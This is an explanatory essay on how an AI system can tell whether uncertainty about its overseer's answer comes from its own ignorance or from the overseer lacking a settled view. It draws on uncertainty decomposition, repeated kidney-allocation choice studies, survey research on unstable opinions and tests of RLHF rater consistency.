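# Telling an AI's ignorance of its overseer's view from the overseer having no settled view

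## Why an overseer's answer can be unpredictable

An AI system's overseer is the person it works for and whose judgment it should follow. The system cannot ask the overseer about everything, so it often acts on a prediction of what the overseer would say. A question it asks the overseer instead of acting on its prediction is called a query. The prediction may be uncertain because the overseer holds a view that the AI does not know, or because the overseer has not yet formed a settled view for the AI to know.

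Take a company that runs a messaging service and lets an AI system handle requests to customer support. A relative of a dead customer asks the company to delete the customer's messages. No such request has come in before. The overseer is the manager in charge of support, and the AI predicts with probability 50% that she would answer "yes, delete them". At least five situations produce that figure:

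- *Unknown view.* The manager is firmly for deletion or firmly against it, and would answer the same way next month. The AI has no evidence about which.
- *Noisy report.* She has a firm view, but it is the end of a long shift and she clicks one of the two buttons without reading. Slips, fatigue and inattention of this sort are reporting noise.
- *Wish for variety.* She is running a trial and wants the company to grant half of these requests, at random, to compare how families react. Her policy is firm. Her single answers vary because she wants them to.
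- *Missing fact.* She would say yes if the customer had asked for deletion before he died and no if he had not, and nobody has found out. If someone presses her for an answer now, she guesses.
- *No settled view.* She has the facts and is paying attention. She would say yes to a message that begins with the family's grief and no to one that gives the same facts but begins with the dead man's privacy, and she has no policy that picks between the two answers.

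A settled view is a disposition to give the same answer to a question on different occasions and in equivalent wordings. Indeterminacy is the lack of a settled view. The manager who is missing a fact is a borderline case, since her guesses vary too, but she has a settled view on each completed version of the question (whether to delete if he asked for it, and whether to delete if he did not). The undecided manager already has the facts and still can't decide. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, use "indeterminacy" differently, for reasoning problems in which someone's preferences are only partly available or no solution exists. They found that leading language models systematically fail to distinguish such problems from ones with a definite answer.

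Inattention alone produces a 50% prediction only if it is total. With milder noise, the AI still predicts 50% if it also doesn't know the manager's view. For example, if it gives even odds to the two views and she misreports hers one time in ten, the probability of either answer is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50%.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the AI's lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the overseer's answers, and it remains even when the AI knows exactly how likely the overseer would be to give each possible answer if asked now. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person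 might be equally unsure about both, but can look the word up.

A single probability doesn't show whether the AI is ignorant of its overseer's view or the overseer has no settled view. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. A Bayesian predicting the next toss averages over every bias the coin might have, and gets a ½ probability of heads for both coins.

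The standard way to separate the two kinds uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals one bit for a 50/50 question and zero for a certain one. Write *q* for the probability that the manager says yes and *Y* for her answer. Then

H(*Y*) = E[H(*Y* | *q*)] + I(*q*; *Y*).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the AI learned *q*. The last term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between *q* and the answer. The table applies this decomposition to the manager. The AI already knows her answer distribution in the last four rows.

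| Situation | What the AI believes about *q* | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown view | 0 or 1, at even odds | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy report: view unknown, one slip in ten | 0.1 or 0.9, at even odds | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Noisy report: random click | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wish for variety | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing fact, answer due now | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No settled view | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

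The split separates an unknown view from the rest, and a second answer from the manager would help show which group she belongs in, since someone with a firm view tends to repeat it. But the last four rows are identical. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, has the same consequence. Anyone who knows the distribution of answers exactly has no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several answers remain possible, and regardless of why they do.

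The same lumping appears in work on predicting people. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) train a language model to predict a person's future answers and to choose the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty. They reason that a teacher who had seen a student answer a very large set of questions could predict the student's later answers almost completely, and they count the remaining error as aleatoric. Their examples of aleatoric error are random noise and "intrinsic uncertainty in the student's own decision process". Grouping the two is reasonable enough for choosing the next question, because more questions would reduce neither.

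The probability that an overseer will say yes isn't enough to decide what to do, because the right action also depends on why her answer varies. Suppose the manager would say yes to deleting the messages 60% of the time. If the other 40% are slips, yes is her view and the AI should delete the messages. If she wants variety, deleting every time would ruin her trial. If she lacks a fact, someone should look for the customer's instructions. If she has no settled view, the 60% mostly reflects how the questions she gets are worded, so it would be odd to treat it as slight support for deletion.

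Models of human choice in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) tend to represent all such variation as error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]). Here *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the formula gives each a 50% probability only if β is zero, so the person chooses at random, or if the options have exactly equal expected utility. It cannot represent a preference gap, where neither option is better but they are not equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that when the data used to align AI systems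 comes from people who must always choose between two options, even ones they cannot compare, a fully rational person can look like one who makes mistakes.

### Disputes over the two terms

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers use both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, or a model's current estimate of the uncertainty that would remain. These quantities can differ. For example, an AI may estimate that the manager's answer is as random as a coin flip when she has held a firm view for years.

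*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (the part that vanishes with more training data) conflicts with the usual measure of it (the mutual-information term above). In Young's construction, all the training data comes from one region, where the answers are coin flips, while the prediction concerns another region, where a hidden bit fixes the answer. No amount of training data reveals the bit, but a single observation from the other region does. The messaging company could easily be in this position. After a million logged decisions about living customers, the AI may still be at 50% on a question about dead ones, even though one query to the overseer would settle it. So uncertainty that doesn't shrink as the logs grow is weak evidence that the overseer has no settled view. "More data" in the definition has to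 include queries to the overseer and facts from other sources.

How unpredictable an overseer's answer is also depends on what the AI conditions on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an additional feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world". In the missing-fact example, the manager's answer stops varying once the description includes the customer's instructions.

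The undecided manager's answer depends on how the question is worded. If the AI writes the message she reads, it may be able to predict with certainty that she will say yes to the version about grief and no to the version about privacy. In that case the AI has no epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty about her answer, yet she still has no settled view. Indeterminacy is therefore a fact about the overseer, and it can't be measured by the AI's uncertainty about her next answer. An AI in this position could also get whichever answer it liked by choosing the wording.

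Variation in the AI's own output also doesn't show that the overseer is undecided. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini stood in for survey respondents. When identical calls were repeated, 29.5% of pairs of answers differed, yet the total variance of the model's answers was only about 0.62 times that of the matched human answers. A model used this way can give varying answers to a question on which the person has a settled view, and it may also give consistent answers when the person has no settled view.

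### Why an AI would predict instead of asking

Answering queries takes the overseer's time, and after a while the overseer answers them less carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, who stop looking closely at what they approve when they must approve command after command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, users approve 97% of the permission prompts. The new default replaces most of those prompts with an automated check of whether the action is safe, not whether the user would approve it.

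Other designs do predict the overseer's answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent can learn from a user's past behaviour when to ask, so that it stops asking a user who always approves web searches. In the 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano based an approach on this kind of prediction. His "approval-directed agents", which *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* looks back on, would do only what their human supervisors would want, so they must predict approval for actions nobody has yet reviewed. Approval fatigue also makes the evidence for such predictions less reliable, because users who approve requests out of tiredness add reporting noise to the log.

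The AI can learn the manager's view about dead customers' messages by asking her, but only if she has one. If she doesn't, she will still answer "yes" or "no", and an AI that stores the answer as her view will apply it to every family that writes in afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people construct preferences partly through the interaction that was supposed to reveal them, so the system helps produce the signal it then follows.

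The source of the uncertainty matters to an agent that can decline, wait or gather information. Some Bayesians would say it is irrelevant to any decision, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that this may hold for an agent that has to decide on the spot. The support system can do all three, and it has a reason to wait because it can still delete the messages next month but can't restore them once they're deleted.

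### The answer after reflection

The main objection is that "no settled view" is just another kind of unknown view. Even if the manager has not made up her mind, there is surely a fact about what she would say if she learned everything relevant and thought it through, and the AI does not know that fact. On this account, the remedy is a better predictor of her considered answer, rather than her hasty one.

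"Thought it through" could describe many different courses of thinking. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes an idealized version of that person would have. Carlsmith worries that the same person could end up with quite different values depending on the order in which they read, learned and experienced things. The manager might spend a week with bereaved families and then a week studying privacy law, and reach the opposite answer from the one she would have reached by doing them in the other order. If so, her answer after reflection depends on the order, and neither answer has a better claim to be her view. Asking her which course of reflection she prefers may not help, because she can be just as undecided about that. Asking her after she has reflected is circular, because many courses of reflection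 would leave her approving of the one she happened to take.

Carlsmith allows that different courses of reflection may converge on some questions, and the objection is right about those. Presumably every sensible course of reflection would lead the manager to refuse to sell the dead man's messages to an advertiser, even if she has never considered the question and would struggle to answer it today. Whether they would also converge on one answer about deleting the messages at a relative's request depends on the manager, and a quick query will not settle it.

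## Asking the same person twice: repeated choices between kidney patients

If the manager at the messaging company answers "delete" today and "keep" next week, what the AI learns depends on why people change their answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this for a moral question in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some of the choices for each person up to ten times over about a week. The descriptions of the patients never changed in substance, so new facts about the patients could not explain a changed answer.

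Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, hours of work per week afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and the chance that the body rejects the kidney. A session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Most of the pairs were random, but six scenarios came up twice in every session. They varied in how much the features conflicted:

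- In two scenarios, one patient was ahead on seven features and the other on one. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life to patient B's 10, but B had waited longer, had two dependents to A's none, had no criminal record, and was ahead on everything else.
- In another two, each patient was ahead on two features and the remaining four were equal.
- In the last two, each patient was ahead on four. A had waited longer and had no criminal record, for example, while B had more dependents and would gain more years of life.

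The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the sides of the screen each time, so that participants wouldn't recognise a scenario. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The results cover only the 404, so they describe people who were fairly attentive and persistent.

### How often people changed their answers

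The first measure is response stability. For a person *i* and a repeated scenario *S*,

RS(*S*; *i*) = (number of times *i* chose their more frequent answer to *S*) / (number of times *i* saw *S*).

Someone who completes all five sessions sees each repeated scenario ten times. If she picks patient A in 7 of the 10, her response stability is 0.7 and her instability is 0.3. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, which occurs when she picks each patient five times.

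An instability of 0.3 means that seven of her ten answers went one way and three went the other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so two of her answers picked at random differ 47% of the time, not 30%. Someone who flips a coin every time scores about 0.38 on average, not 0.5, because ten flips usually don't split evenly. The flips come out 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time.

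On average, participants gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent in the two scenarios where one patient was ahead on seven features.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had already run a smaller version of the experiment with more repetition, up to ten sessions in two weeks, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. On controversial scenarios, people departed from their more frequent answer about 10 to 18% of the time, close to the later result. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated scenarios.

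The second study also allows a rough estimate of how much instability came from carelessness. Choices were 99.0 to 99.6% stable on the three scenarios where almost everyone agreed, and 85.8 to 87.9% stable on the three where people were divided. People who click the wrong button or don't read the question presumably do so on easy questions too, so such slips would explain only about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the controversial scenarios. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window that let them go back, and they went back in under 2% of trials.

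Repeated answers also distinguish an unknown view from an unsettled one better than pooled answers do. In one controversial scenario, participants as a whole chose patient A 52.9% of the time. An AI that knew only this figure would give a new participant about a 50% chance of choosing A, and couldn't tell whether participants firmly supported one patient or the other, or chose at random. The repeated answers favour the first explanation, since average stability was 86.4% and random choices would have scored about 60%. So most of the AI's uncertainty would be about which patient the new participant leans towards, and asking them would remove a good deal of it.

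### Slow answers and hard scenarios

On the controversial scenarios, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (11.4 to 13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). This is the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused the instability. Stability was also no higher among answers that took at least nine seconds (92.1%) than among all answers to repeated scenarios (93.1%).

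Keswani and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts response stability from three things, two of which need defining. They first estimated how much weight β*_F_* a person puts on each feature *F*, using the scenarios that weren't repeated. The difficulty of a choice is then

difficulty(A, B; *i*) = −|Σ*_F_* β*_F_* (A*_F_* − B*_F_*)|,

which is zero when the person's weights put the two patients level and becomes more negative as one pulls ahead. To measure how many features a person uses, the researchers took the entropy of the features' relative importance in a model of that person's choices. It is zero for someone who looks at one feature and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally.

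| Predictor of response stability | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the scenario for that person | −0.043 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of feature importance | −0.117 | 0.014 |
| Mean reaction time (scaled from 0 to 1 for each person) | −0.081 | 0.032 |

The intercept is 0.967. By these figures, going from two equally important features to four raises the entropy by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and lowers predicted stability by about 0.08.

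The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just noise, since it is associated with how difficult people found the choice, how many features they used and how long they thought. The first two associations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When someone answers erratically for any reason, including boredom, a statistical model of their answers gives the features only small weights, so all their choices count as "difficult". The estimated importance also tends to spread over many features, because none predicts the answers well. Careless answering could therefore produce both associations.

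The smaller study partly avoids this problem. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled each person's weights to the same length before computing how close two patients were, so erratic answers no longer led automatically to small differences. Stability on the controversial scenarios still rose with the difference between the patients (r = 0.43). This result and the near-perfect answers to easy scenarios make it likely that people waver mainly when their own priorities put the two patients close together.

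Two processes could make a participant choose differently when shown the same two patients again. She might have fixed priorities but weigh them imprecisely, so that when the patients are nearly equal she sometimes picks the one her priorities rank lower. Or her priorities may vary, so that dependents matter most to her one day and waiting time another, and no fixed ranking of the two patients lies behind her answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated both processes in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When the simulated person had fixed priorities and wavered only on close calls, a Bayesian algorithm that picked the most informative comparisons learned faster than one that picked them at random. When the priorities varied, the algorithm kept this advantage only if the variation was small.

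A third possibility is that the participant is indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can pick a different one each time while following the same policy. A forced choice hides this indifference, which is why the kidney studies in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) let people express indecision.

### Whether people's priorities changed

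Repeated scenarios show that answers vary but not whether the person's way of deciding has changed. For that, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model (a logistic regression) to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability between sessions *j*₁ and *j*₂ is

MS(*j*₁, *j*₂; *i*) = E[(*p*_obs − *p*_exp) / (1 − *p*_exp)],

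where *p*_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models pick the same patient, *p*_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance, and the average runs over random sets of pairs. (The full formula adds a vanishingly small number to the top and bottom, so that a result of 0/0 counts as 1.) Suppose the models from a person's first and second sessions agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks the patient labelled A half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

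A score can fall below 1 even if the person decides in exactly the same way in both sessions, because sixty answers give only rough estimates of eight weights, so the two fitted models differ somewhat. To measure this effect in their own data, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker who follows a strict rule (in the second study, prefer the patient who has waited longer, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on), generated its answers to the scenarios that each participant had seen, and fitted models to each session.

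| Average agreement between session models (random forests) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Invented decision-maker with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Real participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different participants, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore appear even if the person were perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of 7 to 9 points as evidence that participants change how they decide. But the invented decision-maker never makes mistakes. A person with fixed priorities who sometimes misjudged close calls would also fall below 88%, so such mistakes alone could explain the gap. A fairer baseline would add mistakes to the fixed rule at the rate seen in the repeated scenarios.

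The time between sessions gives better evidence of real change. If a person's priorities are fixed and the noise is constant, models from sessions a week apart should agree as much as models from sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew (Spearman's ρ = −0.12, p < 0.001). Their text calls this correlation positive, but the reported value and the figure caption both show it as negative. Some people's priorities probably did drift, but the correlation is weak, and most of the variation in model stability is unrelated to the time between sessions.

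### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure. With a median split, roughly half of the people count as unstable on each measure, whatever the absolute level of instability.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, fewer later |
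| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at the start, fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most features of all, with changing importance |

Three-quarters of participants are stable on both measures or unstable on both, and the two measures correlate strongly (ρ = 0.65), as one would expect if the same noise affects both.

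Over the sessions, the 196 people with stable answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Their own accounts lend some support to the second explanation. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, and the people with stable answers credited more features than their choices reflected. Their scores matched their choices less closely than the scores of people with unstable answers did, though the difference was only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

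The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models weighed many features in much the same way each session but still gave different answers to the same scenario. They may have settled priorities that they apply imprecisely, or they may work out their priorities afresh for each scenario and average out to about the same ones over 60 choices.

Keswani and colleagues report that the importance of features changed greatly from session to session for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. They say that these people may treat each scenario on its own, without trying to be consistent, or may simply answer more randomly. The correlation between the size of the shift and the session number (r = 0.74) doesn't show which explanation is right, because the shift is measured as a running total of squared changes. That total can only go up as sessions pass, and random answers would also raise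 it. This group answered faster than the steady but noisy group, which suggests less deliberation.

Models that predicted people's choices did worst on the least stable group. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers together. Its gap between the same two groups was 0.05, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. For the least stable people, the individual networks also got worse as the training data aged, which is a second sign of drift. This decline was significant for three of the four training sessions.

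Reporting noise and the lack of a settled view can both cause a high error rate, so an AI can't tell from the rate alone which one is responsible. Keswani and colleagues suggest different responses to people with unstable answers, depending on the cause. If a person hasn't formed a preference yet, the AI should keep presenting scenarios and follow the preference they eventually form. If the person has a preference and deliberates in a complicated way, the AI could follow their current preference and point out their inconsistencies. But the researchers say it is hard to identify the cause for an individual from choices alone, even over several sessions, because the data don't show why the person's answers changed. They consider this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices.

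### Converse and Achen on unstable opinions

Survey researchers had the same dispute in the 1960s and 1970s. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, when 10 would have done so by chance. Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no meaningful opinion on these issues. His model, in which some people hold a firm opinion and the rest answer at random, almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electrical power. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same data with a model that allowed for vague questions, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency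 to the questions. On Achen's reading, people had settled opinions that the survey measured badly.

The same numbers could fit both accounts. Suppose 30% of people have a firm opinion and 70% flip a coin. Then 0.30 + 0.70 × ½ = 65% take the same side twice, which is 13 in 20. Suppose instead that everyone has a firm opinion, but each answer comes out wrong 22.6% of the time. Then 0.774² + 0.226² = 65% again take the same side twice. A third interview wouldn't separate the accounts, since both predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side all three times. A fourth would start to, because 26% of people should split two and two if most are flipping coins, and 18% if everyone has an opinion and misreports it at the same rate.

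The kidney experiments repeated scenarios often enough to rule out both of these simple accounts. The same people were steady on easy scenarios and wavered on hard ones, so participants didn't fall into a firm group and a random group. That fits the criticism of Converse's model in *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), which treats having an opinion as a matter of degree. Participants also almost never changed their answers to easy scenarios, so they didn't misreport at one constant rate. And the questions were hardly vague, since every feature had a definite value.

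More careful versions of both readings still fit the results. On the Achen-like reading, a participant has settled priorities, and a forced choice between two patients with eight features each is a crude way to measure them. On the Converse-like reading, she has a settled view about the easy pairs and none about the hard ones. Under either reading, she could pick patient A in 7 out of 10 presentations, and her answers could be less stable when the patients are closely matched. Repeating the scenario a hundred more times would show more precisely how often she picks A, but it wouldn't show which reading explains her choices.

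### What further data would separate the two readings

Part of the work needs no new participants, because Keswani and colleagues have published their data. Their response-stability score combines answers given minutes apart, in the same session, with answers given days apart, and the two could be compared. If answers from the same session disagree as often as answers from different sessions, then people aren't changing their minds between sessions, and the instability comes from imprecision or from the lack of a view. Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that two interviews can't separate real change from random fluctuation, but that political surveys with three or five interviews suggest almost all of the instability is random. The published data could also show whether answers depend on which patient was on the left or which feature came first. An effect of layout would be a kind of framing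 sensitivity, which can be tested more directly by rewording the question.

To get further, researchers need evidence, apart from the answers themselves, that a person has a view. Converse looked for people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that they answered the standard question on that issue much more consistently. Everyone was asked the same question, so vague wording can't fully explain the unstable answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, used a sharper sign, which was whether a person knew which candidate stood to the left of the other on each issue. They combined four economic questions into one score to average out measurement error, and compared Americans' scores in 1972 and 1976. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among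 people who got none right. They concluded that much of the instability was in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

The kidney experiments have no such sign yet. Both used members of the public with no stake in the decision. Transplant doctors, who have had to think about these trade-offs in their work, would make a useful comparison. If they answered the hard scenarios consistently, the question format couldn't explain why other people waver, though the doctors' practice at reading patient profiles might explain some of the difference.

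Asking people for their reasons would help show whether an individual has a settled view. Keswani and colleagues call for data on people's reasoning, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports one way to collect it, interviewing 20 people about how kidneys should be allocated. An experiment could ask for a reason each time a hard scenario comes up. A participant who always says that dependents matter most, but sometimes picks the patient with fewer, is probably applying a settled priority badly. One who cites dependents on Monday and waiting time on Thursday, with equal conviction, probably has no settled priority between them. Researchers would need to check these reasons against the participant's other choices, because people may make up reasons to fit the answer they have just given.

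Experimenters could also show participants their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone with a settled view should choose the answer that fits the priorities she shows in other choices. Someone without one might choose either, and the choice might depend on which patient the screen lists first, so the experimenters would have to randomize that order. Asking people to resolve a conflict can also give them a view they didn't have before, so consistent answers afterwards don't show that they held that view all along.

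## Rewording questions and swapping answers: tests on people who rate AI outputs

AI companies pay people to score a language model's responses or pick the better of two. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model until the reward model scores its responses highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters act as overseers, but the model in training can't get clarification from them about a score. The reward model learns from a rater's score even if she had no settled view.

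Two studies from 2026 looked for ratings of this kind. One compared the scores the same person gave to identical or reworded items. The other secretly swapped the response a person had chosen for the one they had rejected.

### Four kinds of rating

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts ratings into four types and proposes a test and a treatment for each.

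| Type | Where the score comes from | Proposed test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Repeat the item later and look for large changes | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
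| Measurement artifact | Confusion, misuse of the scale or inattention | Change the order of items, look for illogical scores | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be forming | All of the above, plus agreement with related answers | Use for training |

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are both forms of indeterminacy, and measurement artifacts are mostly noise in reporting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't detect when raters consistently interpret the same word differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every consistency check.

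The rewording test measures framing sensitivity, which is how much a person's answer changes when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. In the textbook example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Repeating a question in the same words can't reveal this sensitivity, but rewording it can. Slips and fatigue don't depend on the wording, so they are a poor explanation if the manager at the messaging company always says yes to the version about grief and no to the version about privacy. That pattern is only visible if she sees each wording more than once.

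### One greeting, three scores

To test for non-attitudes, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In that project, 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show raters the number.

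Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person's scores for the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and classified each by hand.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
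| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers called this a non-attitude because no plausible preference about a greeting would produce such scores. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

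The classification depends heavily on the item's content as well as the rater's behaviour. Two of the published cases have the same scores, 100 and 50, but Ghafouri and colleagues classed them differently. They called a polite reply to a thank-you a non-attitude. When a user asked for a short story and got advice about a cookbook, they called it a constructed preference. Because they used content to assign the types, some match between content and type was guaranteed, yet they take the close match as evidence that the types are meaningful. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour.

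Only 4 of the 44 cases concern ethics or politics, where an AI would most need its overseer's judgment. Most of the non-attitudes are about greetings and thanks. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 another may be quite sure it's fine but have no view about where "fine" belongs on a slider. For such content, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the response is acceptable.

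It's also unclear how many of these ratings were made on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the software showed two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, so some of the repeated ratings were probably made at the same time. Kirk and colleagues also report a spike of scores at exactly 50 from people who left the slider where it started. Those scores are noise, and four of the nine PRISM cases that the later paper describes, including the greeting, contain a 50.

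The researchers selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, so the 57% is a share of the large inconsistencies, not of all ratings. Kirk and colleagues examined a different set of 44 cases, not selected for disagreement, in which one person scored identical replies to the same prompt. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. This suggests that loose use of the slider usually accounts for a few points, not 15 or more, at least when people rate identical replies together.

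It is harder to say how often large gaps occur. The main analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues covers 683 pairs of similar PRISM items, and the scores differ by at least 15 points in 20% of them. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs, and 55% of them have gaps that large. If the larger set pairs items by prompt alone, it includes good and bad replies to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently.

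### Two wordings of one request

To test framing sensitivity, Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI to answer helpfully. Each person saw every prompt once, in random order. Ghafouri and colleagues used sentence-similarity software to find seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher then judged that three pairs were equivalent and that one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four.

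On the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The widest gap came from one person who gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, phrased in different technical language.

| Equivalent pair | Gaps over 30 points | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording |
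|---|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at a bank | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large gaps to wording, but nobody rated the same wording twice, so we don't know how far apart the ratings would have been without any rewording. In the security pair, more than a fifth of people changed their ratings by over 30 points, yet the average barely changed because the moves up and down nearly cancelled out. Either general instability or wording that affects different people in opposite ways could produce this pattern, and the data can't separate the two.

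The reactor pair is better evidence that the phrasing mattered, because the average fell by 15 points, but it's less clear that the two prompts are equivalent. One presents the aim as getting more power out of the reactor, which a reader could mistake for ordinary engineering. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request at different levels of harm and kept at most two, so two similar prompts in this dataset may differ in harm by design. Text similarity doesn't rule this out, since the same threshold also picked out the four pairs that the researcher judged unequal. The two prompts about the bank ask different questions, one about which degrees its senior executives usually have and the other about where its chief executive went to college, and are equivalent only in being harmless.

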